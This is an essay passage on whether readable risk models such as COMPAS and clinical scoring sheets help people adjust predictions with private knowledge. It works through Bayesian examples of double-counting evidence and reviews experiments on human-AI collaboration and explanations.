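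| Prior arrests | Arrested again | With a drug problem | Not arrested again | With a drug problem | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 400 (50%) | 1.2 |
| Three or fewer | 100 | 6 (6%) | 3,200 | 160 (5%) | 1.2 |
| Everyone | 300 | 126 (42%) | 4,000 | 560 (14%) | 3 |

Across the whole population, drug problems are three times as common among people who are arrested again as among those who are not. An experienced judge might well have noticed this. But drug problems are also much more common among people with long arrest records, which the model already takes into account. Among people with more than three arrests, the ratio is only 1.2.

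A defendant with a long arrest record has a predicted risk of 20%. Learning that the defendant also has a drug problem should raise it to 120 out of 520, or about 23%. A judge who multiplies the odds by 3 instead gets 43%. The judge's beliefs about drugs and crime are all true, but this calculation counts much of the same evidence twice, once through the arrest record and again through the drug problem.

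The same figures also provide the best argument for reading the model. Suppose the model ignored prior arrests and gave everyone the average risk of 7%. Its prediction would then not reflect drug problems even indirectly, so the right ratio would be 3. The risk of a person with a drug problem would be 126 out of 686, or about 18%. The correct adjustment for the same fact is therefore 3 with one model and 1.2 with another, and a user who doesn't know which facts the model uses cannot tell which adjustment to apply.

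But reading the model shows only that it used prior arrests and did not use drug problems. It doesn't give the user either number. To get 1.2, the judge has to know how often drug problems occur among people with long records who are arrested again and among people with equally long records who aren't. Those are facts about defendants and crime, so the ratio is task knowledge, in the terms used earlier. Chen and colleagues have a theorem about why explanations of a model cannot supply such knowledge.

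The same formula shows when the fourth step holds. If the true ratio is $r$, multiplying the model's odds by any number between 1 and $r^2$ brings them closer to the right odds, in proportional terms. With a true ratio of 3, the user can multiply by anything between 1 and 9 and still improve the estimate, but with a true ratio of 1.2, anything above 1.44 makes it worse. Users have more room for error when the effect is large, so a user who can't tell large effects from small ones may do better to leave the model's number alone unless the fact is something like a broken leg.

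The starting number also has to be right. The 2HELPS2B seizure score gives patients with 2 points a risk of 27%, but the rate among new patients with that score was 34%. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises 27% to 53% and 34% to 61%, so the adjusted risk is still too low. The three arrest rules come without probabilities, so the judge has no odds to multiply.

### When the user has an opinion of the whole case

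Judges and doctors usually have an overall impression, perhaps that the risk is around 40%, rather than one labelled fact and a ratio to go with it. The model provides its own estimate. Decision theorists have long studied how to combine two such estimates. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, proposed that decision-makers treat an expert's opinion as evidence like any other and interpret it using what they know about the expert. A judge could treat a model's prediction in the same way.

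Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept that this is the correct method but think it asks too much of people. To apply it fully, a person would need to have a view in advance of how likely the expert is to give each possible opinion if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. They suggest multiplying the two people's odds as a shortcut. If both started from the same base rate, it has to come out once, because otherwise it counts twice:

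$$\text{combined odds}=\frac{\text{person's odds}\times\text{model's odds}}{\text{odds at the base rate}}.$$

Suppose that 20% of defendants are arrested again, and the judge and the model each put this defendant's risk at 40%. The formula gives 64%. This is higher than both estimates, which makes sense if the judge and the model have separate reasons for thinking the defendant riskier than average, because those reasons together are stronger than either alone. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, and point out that averaging the two estimates can never produce it.

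Forgetting the base rate gives a very different answer. Multiplying the odds of two 40% estimates without dividing by the base-rate odds gives 31%. This is because the calculation treats any estimate below 50% as evidence against arrest, even though 40% is evidence for arrest in a population where only 20% are arrested.

The 64% is correct only if the judge and the model have independent evidence. More precisely, among people who will be arrested, the judge's evidence must be no more common when the model's evidence is present, and the same must hold among people who won't be. If the judge reached 40% by looking at the same age and the same record as the model, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer should stay at 40%. Easwaran and colleagues show that when people who share a piece of evidence multiply their opinions, that evidence is counted once per person. If the judge and the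 model have both used a fact with a ratio of 3, it is counted as 9 and raises a 20% risk to 69%, when the right answer is 43%.

In practice, judges usually have the file that supplied the model's inputs, so the overlap must be large. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, worked through an example of combining two sets of observations whose exact overlap is known. People can't inspect their own impressions that precisely. A judge who feels that a defendant is a 40% risk can't tell that, say, two thirds of the feeling came from the arrest record and one third from the defendant's manner in court.

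Even independent evidence does not always justify multiplying two people's odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss two people who privately flip the same coin, which may be biased. Suppose each starts with no idea of the bias, flips the coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. Each then puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 73%. If they pooled all 40 flips, they would put it at 74%. Multiplying their odds would give 88%, which is far too high because each set of flips bears on the next toss only through what it reveals about the coin's bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a slightly adjusted average of the two opinions is correct here. Multiplying would work if the two instead shared their probabilities for each possible value of the bias.

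Much of a professional's experience is like those coin flips. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of patients with bleeding from the gut knows roughly how often such patients get worse, and the model estimates the same rate from thousands of records. If the two estimates are close, the nurse has reason to be more confident in the rate but hardly any reason to raise it. Noticing that this particular patient is confused and clammy is a different sort of evidence, and it can justify an estimate well above both.

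Someone who has all of the model's information and more may still have reason to use its prediction. Easwaran and colleagues' rule implies that a party with strictly more evidence should ignore the other's opinion, and that the less informed party should adopt the better-informed one. But the rule assumes that the better-informed party uses the evidence well. Meehl's 20 studies are a strong reason to doubt that people do, at least when they combine many facts in their heads.

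A more promising procedure is to start with the model's number, set aside one's overall impression, and adjust only for specific facts that the model leaves out. A readable model seems most useful here, because users can see which facts it already counts, such as the seven lines of the stroke list or the six items of the seizure score. The procedure prevents the cruder mistake of raising a defendant's risk for a long record when the score already includes the record, but it doesn't remove the drug-problem error, in which the fact is absent from the model but a feature that goes with it is present.

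### Would a list of features do as well?

If the main benefit is knowing which information the model already uses, the model may not need to be readable. The owner of a black box could publish a list of its features instead. Researchers call this feature transparency and have tested it in experiments. In the broken-leg case, the professor's friends needed to know only that the formula had no term for injuries, which suggests that such a list may often be enough.

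COMPAS is an awkward example for Rudin here. Rudin and colleagues note that the company's documentation states which questionnaire items go into each part of the score, although the company keeps the weights secret. Anyone can therefore check that the current charge is not included. If judges don't know this, one sentence printed next to the score would tell them, without any change to the model.

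Such a list is useful only if it is accurate and people read it correctly, and with COMPAS neither is certain. Researchers have often described the tool as using 137 inputs. The company, equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of these items record a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. A judge who had only the questionnaire might assume that the score used every answer, and so fail to adjust for facts the score leaves out.

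The published formula may be unreliable too. It describes the score as a straight-line function of age, but when Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the score from Florida data, the effect of age appeared to weaken as people got older. It fell from 0.056 points per year below the age of 33 to 0.021 above 50. They can't prove this without access to the model, which is part of their complaint. However, these are objections to secrecy, so they would not apply to a complicated model whose code was public.

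Readability helps much more when an input is wrong than when one is missing. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was denied parole and then found an error on his COMPAS form. He knew which answer was wrong, but he couldn't show that it had affected his score, because the weights were secret. With a readable model, he could have corrected the answer and added up the points again. He couldn't have added a missing input this way, because the model would have assigned it no points.

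Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, claim more strongly that black boxes in medicine turn computer-aided decisions into automated ones because physicians can't follow the reasoning. This seems exaggerated, since a physician who knows that a black box doesn't use medication records can still take into account that a patient is on blood thinners. But the physician can't see how the model arrived at its prediction from the data it did use, which might matter in two ways.

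A feature can be on a model's feature list without affecting a particular prediction. The stroke rule list uses age, so age would appear on any list of its features. But the 68-year-old with a past mini-stroke gets his 23.8% from a rule that does not mention age. A doctor who knows how age affects the risk of people with mini-strokes could reasonably take his age into account as well. Only someone who can see the rules would realise that the prediction leaves age out. A person with just the feature list would assume that the model had already accounted for his age, and would not adjust for it.

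Users can also get a rough idea of how large an adjustment should be from the weights of related features, which is probably Rudin's best reply. For example, a neurologist might notice an unusual EEG pattern that isn't on the 2HELPS2B sheet. If it seems about as ominous as isolated discharges, which get one point, adding one point is a sensible first guess, and would move a patient from 27% risk to 50%. A bare list of features would give the neurologist no such scale. A post-hoc ranking of influential features might provide one, but only if it described the black box correctly.

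The hint is useful but limited, because the neurologist still has to draw on knowledge of seizures to judge whether the pattern is as ominous as isolated discharges. Comparing the pattern with a related feature can also mislead, because the features most like the new fact are the most likely to overlap with it. If the unusual pattern nearly always appears with isolated discharges, the score of a patient who has both already includes most of the points that the pattern should add. The printed weights also come from a model built without the new item, and adding it to the model could change the other weights.

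In the drug-problem example, having more than three prior arrests raises the odds of another arrest eightfold, from 100:3,200 to 200:800. A judge who saw that weight and reasoned that a drug problem is a similar warning sign, and so must count about as much, would raise the defendant's estimated risk from 20% to 67%. The correct estimate is still 23%, and the judge would have done better without seeing the weight.

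The weights are safer as a check on very large adjustments. If the strongest item on a score sheet multiplies the odds by 7, someone who wants to multiply them by 20 for a fact that isn't on the sheet should have a very good reason, like a broken leg. This rule of thumb would catch some of the cases Meehl worried about, in which people wrongly think they have found a broken leg. But it would miss a judge who multiplies by 3 when the right number is 1.2, since 3 looks reasonable next to the weights on the sheet.

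## What people do when they know something the model does not

Someone who knows a fact that a model leaves out should, in theory, start from the model's prediction and adjust it only for that fact. Several research teams have tested whether people do this, usually by giving participants information withheld from an algorithm. Many participants instead formed their own opinion of the whole case and then averaged it with the algorithm's prediction.

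### Splitting the difference

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products, with an algorithm's predictions to help them. The participants' private information was valuable for some predictions and not for others. An invented formula shows why that matters. Let demand depend on two features of each product:

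$$\text{demand} = 131 + 1.6\times\text{public feature} + 0.75\times\text{private feature} + \text{noise}.$$

In this example, the algorithm uses only the public feature, while the participant can see both.

Suppose a product has a public feature of 50 and a private feature of 100. The algorithm predicts 131 + 80, or 211. The private feature adds another 75, so the best prediction is 286. A participant who looks at both features might guess 270, which is 16 too low. If the participant then sees the algorithm's 211 and moves halfway towards it, the new guess is 240.5, which is 45.5 too low, nearly three times the original error.

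If a product has the same public feature but a private feature of 0, the algorithm's 211 is already the best prediction. A participant who guesses 195 and again moves halfway toward 211 ends up at 203, and would have done better to copy the algorithm.

Participants tended to give their own guess nearly the same weight every time, however useful their private information was. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting. It led people to follow the algorithm too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't, and it raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

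A little algebra shows why no fixed weight can work well for both products. Let $p$ be the correct adjustment for the private feature and $e$ the person's own mistake, so that the person's guess is the algorithm's prediction plus $p+e$. If the person gives that guess a weight of $w$ and the algorithm the rest, the final error (ignoring noise) is

$$w\,e-(1-w)\,p.$$

A smaller $w$ reduces the effect of the person's mistakes but discards more of their private information. For the first product, $p$ is 75, $e$ is −16 and $w$ is one half, so the original mistake adds 8 units of error and the averaging adds 37.5. For the second product, $p$ is 0, so any $w$ above 0 only adds error.

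Averaging can still be sensible. If $p$ and $e$ are unrelated and about equally large over many products, equal weights cut the mean squared error to half of what the person or the algorithm would achieve alone. A team that averages can therefore meet the standard of complementary performance while making only half the correction that each private fact warrants.

Companies have found averaging useful too. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews older research on business forecasting, including Blattberg and Hoch's study of five companies. Managers' forecasts there explained about 25% of the variation that the statistical models had missed, and combining the two kinds of forecast improved accuracy. Blattberg and Hoch's title describes the combination as half model and half manager. Equal weighting makes sense for a company that can't tell what went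 into either forecast, but the manager who made one of them should be able to say which part of it came from a fact the model lacks.

People don't seem to learn to use extra information well through practice alone. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor that Feddersen describes, participants forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach from past sales, and then received a statistical forecast, the temperature, or both. They paid more attention to the temperature when it predicted sales well. But they used it less effectively than they could have, and didn't rely on it more as the experiment went on.

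### Telling people what the model leaves out

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment, feature transparency cut prediction error by 25%, even with a black-box algorithm. In a third experiment, they cut error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

The guess of 270 shows how the third approach can help. It is 16 too low. Perhaps 11 of that comes from underrating the public feature and 5 from valuing the private feature at 70 instead of 75. A participant who drops the opinion about the public feature, which the algorithm handles better anyway, and simply adds 70 to 211 gets 281. (*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people for this adjustment and nothing else.)

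These results support Rudin's claim that people need to know what a prediction leaves out. They are harder to reconcile with her claim that the model should be readable, because participants improved without seeing how the algorithm combined its inputs.

However, knowing what the model lacks is not enough to correct its prediction. The participant in the invented example also needs task knowledge, namely that each unit of the private feature adds about 0.75 to demand. In that example, the private feature does not overlap with the information the algorithm uses. The prediction is the full formula with one term missing, so anyone who knows the size of that term can add all of it. A judge who added the full effect of a defendant's drug problem to a prediction would count much of the evidence twice, because the model's other inputs already reflect it.

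Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, ran a similar test with house prices. They recruited 664 people in the United States, some through Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's predicted price, and then predicted what the house had sold for. The model used only five of the eight facts, because the researchers had withheld from it the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the material and finish, and the type of heating. Participants practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each one, and then priced 12 more without feedback.

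One group was told nothing about the three facts the model lacked. A second group was told at the start which facts they were. A third group was told at the start and again with every house, with the three facts highlighted.

| Reminders of what the model lacked | How much closer than the model to the true price, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, before practice | $15,560 |
| Before practice and with every house | $20,226 |

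All three groups beat the model, by about $17,800 on average. But neither kind of reminder made people significantly more accurate than those who got none.

Most participants probably didn't need reminding. Even those who got no message learned to use the bathrooms and the finish to correct the model, and 80% of participants across the three groups mentioned at least one hidden fact when they described their method. With eight facts to scan and a dozen corrected examples, people can find out for themselves where a model falls short. Holstein and colleagues suspect that reminders would help more where users face hundreds of facts and get no quick feedback. That seems likely, but their experiment couldn't test it.

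The result also does not establish complementary performance. Every participant saw the model's price, so there is no comparison group to show how well people would have done without it. Some participants said they had ignored the price. One experienced participant disregarded the model's predictions altogether because they knew it was missing information.

A single early reminder worsened the predictions of less experienced participants, the roughly three quarters of the sample who had not spent much time browsing homes for sale. They tended to predict higher prices, but they made no better use of the facts hidden from the model than similar participants who received no reminder. They apparently learned that something was wrong with the model without learning how to correct for it. Holstein and colleagues think the reminder may simply have reduced their trust in the model. Repeating which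 facts were missing for each house removed this harm.

Without constant reminders, the 172 more experienced participants relied on their own reading of the whole house, including facts that the model had already used. With reminders, their predictions followed the model's price and the facts hidden from the model much more closely. One participant described starting from the model's price, assuming that this price was for a house that was average on the hidden facts, then adjusting up or down. This is very close to the procedure that theory recommends. Errors were also smaller with reminders, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

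That participant's assumption needs refining, because a model that isn't given the number of bathrooms predicts roughly the average price of houses that match on the features it does use. If newer houses usually have two bathrooms, the predicted price of a new house already reflects two bathrooms. So the participant should compare this house with similar ones, not with the average house in town.

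The type of heating could have led people to count the same information twice. It predicted prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, because the facts already in the model carried most of the same information. Holstein and colleagues saw no sign of people counting it twice, and only 4% mentioned it. But 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so people had little variation to notice. The experiment therefore provides much weaker evidence about how people handle information that overlaps with the model's than about how they handle information the model lacks.

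*Warnings and Endorsements* deals with a different kind of gap, in which the case lies outside the range of the model's training data. A list of features alone would not reveal this problem, because the model uses the relevant feature but was not trained on values like the one in this case. Showing participants warnings and endorsements together brought their predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones.

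### Evidence that the person and the model share

Professionals do have trouble when their own knowledge overlaps with the model's information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The August 2026 revision reports the same findings.

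Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own observations. When a radiologist and an AI both flag a scan, their assessments may be based on the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the assessments were independent.

These errors can partly cancel out, which makes them harder to fix. In the earlier example, the two estimates were both 40% and the base rate was 20%. If both estimates rest on the same evidence, the right answer is 40%, but someone who treats them as independent arrives at 64%. Someone who also gives the AI half its proper weight (by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio) arrives at 52%, which is closer to the right answer. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without also teaching them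 to account for shared evidence, could make their answers worse in cases like this.

Showing radiologists how the AI works might help with underweighting. Showing which features it uses would help very little with overlap, because an AI that reads scans has one main input and the radiologist is looking at it too. Radiologists need to know how much of their own impression comes from things the AI also picked up, and even a perfectly readable model would show them only the AI's side of that comparison.

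*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and combines it imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. One of the two main factors in the model is how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. By that measure, a mediocre AI that draws on information an expert lacks may be more useful to that expert than a very accurate AI that mostly duplicates the expert's knowledge.

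Overconfidence may also explain much of this underweighting. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and a co-author (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. If that holds for doctors and judges, a more readable model addresses the smaller part of the problem. People would need a better idea of how often they themselves are wrong, which they can't get from details about the model.

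The practical advice from both studies is discouraging for human-AI teams. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. In the fact-checking study, the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and left the rest to people, who could see its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

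Experts can benefit from AI. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Screening by radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. The trial tested AI support as a whole and did not test explanations, so it does not show whether the radiologists would have done better or worse if they had known more about how the AI reached its results.

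### Seeing how the prediction came about

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) reported a preregistered experiment in which 752 people with private information decided whether to accept or override an AI's recommendation. Some of them saw the AI's reasoning, a fuller explanation than a list of features. Whether brief or extensive, the reasoning made people trust the AI more and agree with it more often, and they made less use of what only they knew.

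This is the most direct evidence against the idea that seeing more of the reasoning helps people contribute their own knowledge. It doesn't quite refute Rudin, because a written argument for a recommendation can persuade people without showing what the recommendation leaves out, whereas a scoring sheet contains no argument. But a scoring sheet may still be persuasive, since a nurse who adds up nine sensible-looking items might come to feel that the total has covered everything.

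Feddersen tested a model closer to a scoring sheet, which forecasts sales of Walmart food products by adding up four parts. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, it started with a general sales level of 72, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which makes about 70. Participants reviewed 14-day forecasts. One group saw only the final forecast, another also saw the parts, and a third saw the parts and could change each one separately, for instance by raising every Monday at once.

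| What participants saw | Share of forecasts they changed | Size of changes | Error compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Forecast and its parts | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Forecast and parts they could change | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 |

(A size of 1 would mean that the changes added up to as much as a perfect correction would have required. An error above 1 means that people made the forecasts worse.)

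People who could see the parts made smaller changes overall. On average, all three groups were slightly less accurate than the model, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from one another's. When people in the third group made changes, the results varied widely because dragging one handle could shift many days at once. The group that saw no explanation was the most satisfied and rated its own understanding of the model highest.

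The participants had no private information beyond what they could spot in a graph of past sales. Feddersen admits that this gave their adjustments little chance of improving on the model, while a bonus for beating it encouraged them to adjust anyway. The groups may also have differed from the start, because experienced online workers could have chosen the version without explanations, which was quicker and so paid better per hour. The experiment therefore tests whether people leave predictions alone when they have little to add, and its evidence on that question is somewhat weak.

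Holding back from adjusting a prediction helps people who have nothing to add, but it hurts someone who has just heard that a supplier is about to run out of stock. Chen, Gao and Liang's participants also held back when they saw the model's reasoning, even though they did have something to add. Both results are consistent with the simple explanation that showing people how a prediction was made leads them to defer to it more, whether or not they should. An experiment that combined Feddersen's readable forecasts with real private information could test this properly.

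One product in Feddersen's data suggests that people can still catch an obvious error. Participants could see from the graph alone that the model's forecast was too low compared with recent sales, and their changes improved it considerably. Across the ten products, people improved forecasts on average only where a much simpler formula would also have beaten the model.

### Overrides at work

People who adjust forecasts for a living know their products, customers and colleagues, but few have a researcher to tell them which facts the model lacks. Their adjustments have had mixed results. Mathews and Diamantopoulos studied a UK healthcare company over several years and found that managers' adjustments improved accuracy overall, although the managers were too optimistic. The managers were good at identifying which forecasts needed correcting, and their large adjustments helped more often than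 their small ones. Fildes and Goodwin found a similar pattern in a UK pharmaceutical company, where large downward adjustments improved accuracy but upward ones, especially small ones, reduced it on average.

These patterns, which Feddersen's review brings together, fit the broken-leg argument. A planner who cuts a forecast drastically probably has a specific reason, such as a lost contract. A small increase is more likely to reflect a vague feeling or a wish to look involved. Some of the pharmaceutical managers also made changes to please colleagues who liked smooth-looking forecasts. No explanation of the model would prevent those changes, because the managers weren't making them to improve accuracy.

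The kind of knowledge also matters. Edmundson, Lawrence and O'Connor compared people who knew a particular product with people who knew only the industry, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. Facts about a specific product are more likely to add information the model lacks, since the sales history may already reflect most general industry knowledge.

Planners also hear rumours, and people are bad at discounting them. In an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, participants persistently acted on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and gave the direction of a change but not its size. If sales rise by 100 units when a rumour of an increase is right and fall by 100 when it is wrong, the expected change is a rise of 25 units (62.5 − 37.5). Someone who believes the rumour and adds the full 100 to the forecast will be right most of the time,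 but 200 units out whenever the rumour is wrong. Adding 25 gives a lower average squared error (9,375 compared with 15,000), so it is better if large errors are especially harmful.

Child-welfare hotlines come closer to the decisions that worry Rudin. Screeners decide whether a report of maltreatment needs investigating, helped by a risk score that a model calculates from administrative records. They also hear what the caller says, which is not an input to the model. Holstein and colleagues summarise a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who found that screeners did not follow the scores indiscriminately. The screeners used other information to avoid some of the false negatives that relying on the score alone would have produced.

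Yet in interviews, screeners said they were unsure which information the model had, and asked for an interface that would show them. Only some realised that the model had no access to what callers said. Rudin could only guess that many judges don't know what COMPAS omits, but the interviews show similar confusion among these screeners.

The field evidence on judges that Holstein and colleagues cite is mostly about fairness. Studies of risk scores in court, including Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, suggest that judges who follow the scores only in some cases may widen disparities between demographic groups. In child welfare, by contrast, screeners' discretion seems to have narrowed disparities compared with the scores alone. Neither finding shows whether the overrides made the predictions more accurate.

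That question is hard to answer outside a laboratory because people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If a screener dismisses a call, nobody investigates, and the records don't show what an investigation would have found. If a judge raises a defendant's estimated risk and keeps them in jail, nobody learns whether they would have been arrested again. The judge can't check whether the adjustment was right, whereas the participants who predicted house prices could learn from feedback how much their private facts were worth.

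## Understanding the model, understanding the task and recognising errors

The claim that an explanation "helps users understand" could mean that it helps them understand the model, understand the task or recognise the model's errors. A clerk may add up a bleeding score correctly without knowing whether the patient is in danger, while a doctor who has never seen the scoring sheet may be able to tell at a glance. A statistician who has never met a patient may know from old records that the score runs too low for a certain group.

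Chen and colleagues define these separately. Write $X$ for the features of a case. The true rule $f$ gives the right answer for that case, the model $g$ gives the prediction, and model error $z$ marks the cases where the two differ:

$$z(X)=1 \text{ if } f(X)\neq g(X),\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

For the three arrest rules, $g(X)$ is the "yes" or "no" that the list gives for a defendant, $f(X)$ is whether the police will in fact arrest that defendant within two years, and $z(X)$ is 1 if the list gets it wrong. (Two defendants with the same features can turn out differently, so $f$ should really be a probability. Chen and colleagues mostly use fixed answers because they make the reasoning easier to follow.)

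Researchers test whether people understand a model by asking them to guess its output, whether they understand the task by asking for their own final answer, and whether they recognise errors by checking whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of explanations and found that every measure of understanding concerned the model, the right answer or the errors. A study can therefore show that people understand a model much better, as measured by how well they guess its output, without showing that they make better decisions.

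Anyone who sees a yes-or-no prediction and knows it is wrong also knows the right answer. This isn't true of predicted risks. A neurologist who learns that 27% is the wrong figure for patients with 2 points on the seizure score still has to find out whether the right figure is higher or lower.

People also need different things from an explanation, so one that helps a defendant could be of little use to a judge. Judges and doctors mainly want the right answer, while a defendant or loan applicant may care more about how the model works and whether it made a mistake, because they may want to appeal.

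### Tasks that people can already do

In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, the model imitates a judgement that people make well, such as naming the object in a photograph or the topic of a news article. In a discovery task, such as predicting arrests or spotting fake hotel reviews, people don't reliably know the answer, and researchers hope the model has found something people haven't. Most real tasks fall between the two. Judging whether a beer review is favourable is close to pure emulation for a fluent reader.

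Explanations are of little use to the user of an emulation model, at least for the case at hand, because the user knows the right answer and can easily see when the prediction is wrong. A developer may still want to know why the model classified an article about cricket as "wildlife", because the reason would help to predict which other articles it will misclassify. But the arguments over readable risk models are nearly all about discovery tasks, where the user can't tell just by looking whether a prediction is wrong.

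### Why an explanation adds no evidence

For discovery tasks, Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about what an explanation can add once the user has seen the prediction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The explanation comes from the model alone. It may list influential features or show the rule that applied, but nobody consulted the true answer to produce it.
2. The prediction is already the best guess that the model can make about the true answer.
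3. So once the user has seen the prediction, the explanation contains no further evidence about the true answer.
4. It contains no further evidence about errors either, because an error is just a mismatch between the prediction, which the user has seen, and the true answer.
5. A user who knows nothing about the task therefore does best to copy the prediction every time, and complementary performance is impossible.

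According to a companion theorem, an explanation can help users who haven't seen the prediction, but only to guess what the model will predict.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien now understands the model better, because it has learned that the model associates this string of symbols with this label. A human reader might notice that the article is about the finances of a company that makes basketballs and conclude that the label is wrong, but the alien can't do this however many words the model highlights.

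People can recognise a model's errors by comparing its explanation with what they know about the task. Chen and colleagues describe two such comparisons. One concerns relevance, as when a judge sees that a prediction depends on race and distrusts it. The other concerns mechanism, as when the model treats more education as a reason to expect reoffending and the judge believes the opposite. Either comparison can reveal an error if the judge's belief is correct, but that belief may be wrong. In one set of reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because people inventing a stay tended to name the city when they had no details about the street or neighbourhood. Most readers would dismiss this sign as absurd, and a reader who did so would have overruled some correct predictions.

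### Where the argument could fail

The first step implicitly excludes records of how a model's predictions compared with the true answers. Chen and colleagues suggest telling users that the model is right 90% of the time (an invented figure) when "Chicago" is an important feature. Even the alien could use that, because someone else has already compared the predictions with the true answers. Similarly, a table might show that 34% of patients with 2 points on the seizure score had seizures when the formula predicted 27%. A user could correct the prediction from the table without understanding either the formula or the brain. So users can recognise errors from a model's record without understanding the model or the task. But a black box can come with such a table too, so this does not favour readable models.

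The second step assumes that the model cannot give a bad prediction while holding information that would improve it. This is a strong assumption, and Chen and colleagues state it openly. If a scoring sheet lists 3, 2 and 4 points but prints a total of 8, anyone who can add will get a better score than the sheet did, without any medical knowledge. Errors like that should be rare in a computer program, but a more common problem is a model that calculates a probability and shows only "yes". The best answer is "yes" whether the hidden figure is 51% or 99%, but if the figures are reliable, a "yes" at 51% is much more likely to be wrong. Revealing the figure would then help the user to recognise errors, which the theorem seems to rule out. Chen and colleagues could reply that the figure is part of the prediction, or that the user has to know that it is reliable, which is a fact about the world.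 Both replies seem fair, but they show that the theorem's claim about errors depends on what counts as part of the prediction.

The theorem also takes the features as given. The prisoner who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form didn't need to know criminology to benefit from seeing the weights, only his own history and how to add. This is probably the clearest case in which a readable model helps someone with no task knowledge, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

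Finally, the theorem concerns one prediction at a time. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to repeated use and conclude that people's understanding of the truth still can't go beyond what the model contains unless they bring knowledge of their own. They could, however, learn what the model contains. A novice who memorised the three arrest rules could predict arrests without a computer and be right about two thirds of the time. That is better than knowing nothing, but the novice would be wrong in exactly the cases where the rules are wrong.

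### What this means for private information

Rudin's judge knows that the charge is kidnapping or that the defendant has a drug problem, and has views on how such facts affect the risk of a new arrest. Those views are task knowledge, and the theorem explicitly allows for users who have it. The theorem therefore does not refute the argument for readable models, but it does show that the argument requires the user to know what the private fact implies.

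The patient on blood thinners shows that a user can have the fact and still not meet that condition. Users who know the task also need some understanding of the model. In the drug-problem example, a judge who knew both likelihood ratios would still have to find out whether the model counts prior arrests before choosing which one to use.

The third step of Rudin's argument is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form. Users who see what a model leaves out learn which parts of their own knowledge to use, but not how far to adjust the prediction.

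### Too much knowledge or too little

The theorem implies that explanations are useful only to people who know something about the task but don't already know the answer.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a stronger form of the first half. They imagine an ideal reasoner who has seen the features and the prediction and knows how often each outcome follows every combination of them. An explanation computed from those features and that prediction cannot improve this reasoner's decisions, just as a summary cannot help someone who remembers the whole document. The prediction is also redundant if the reasoner has all the features the model used to make it.

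Guo and colleagues point out that anyone who expects explanations to help must be assuming that people fail to extract everything from the facts in front of them. In practice everyone misses some of what the facts show, so explanations can be useful. For example, a radiologist may miss a faint shadow, see that the AI has highlighted it, and then recognise what it is. The highlighting added no information to the scan, but it let the radiologist apply their medical judgement to something they had missed. An explanation might likewise help a nurse who knows that blood thinners matter but would have forgotten to ask about them.

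So explanations can still help people who can judge a reason when they see it but wouldn't have reached the answer alone. Most doctors and judges are plausibly in this group, but it is less clear that crowdworkers are.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments near opposite ends of the range of prior task knowledge. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were favourable, which they could already do well. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, as the theorem predicts. In the second, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they could barely do. Highlighting the influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. This seems to contradict the theorem, because people who know almost nothing about fake reviews should have gained nothing.

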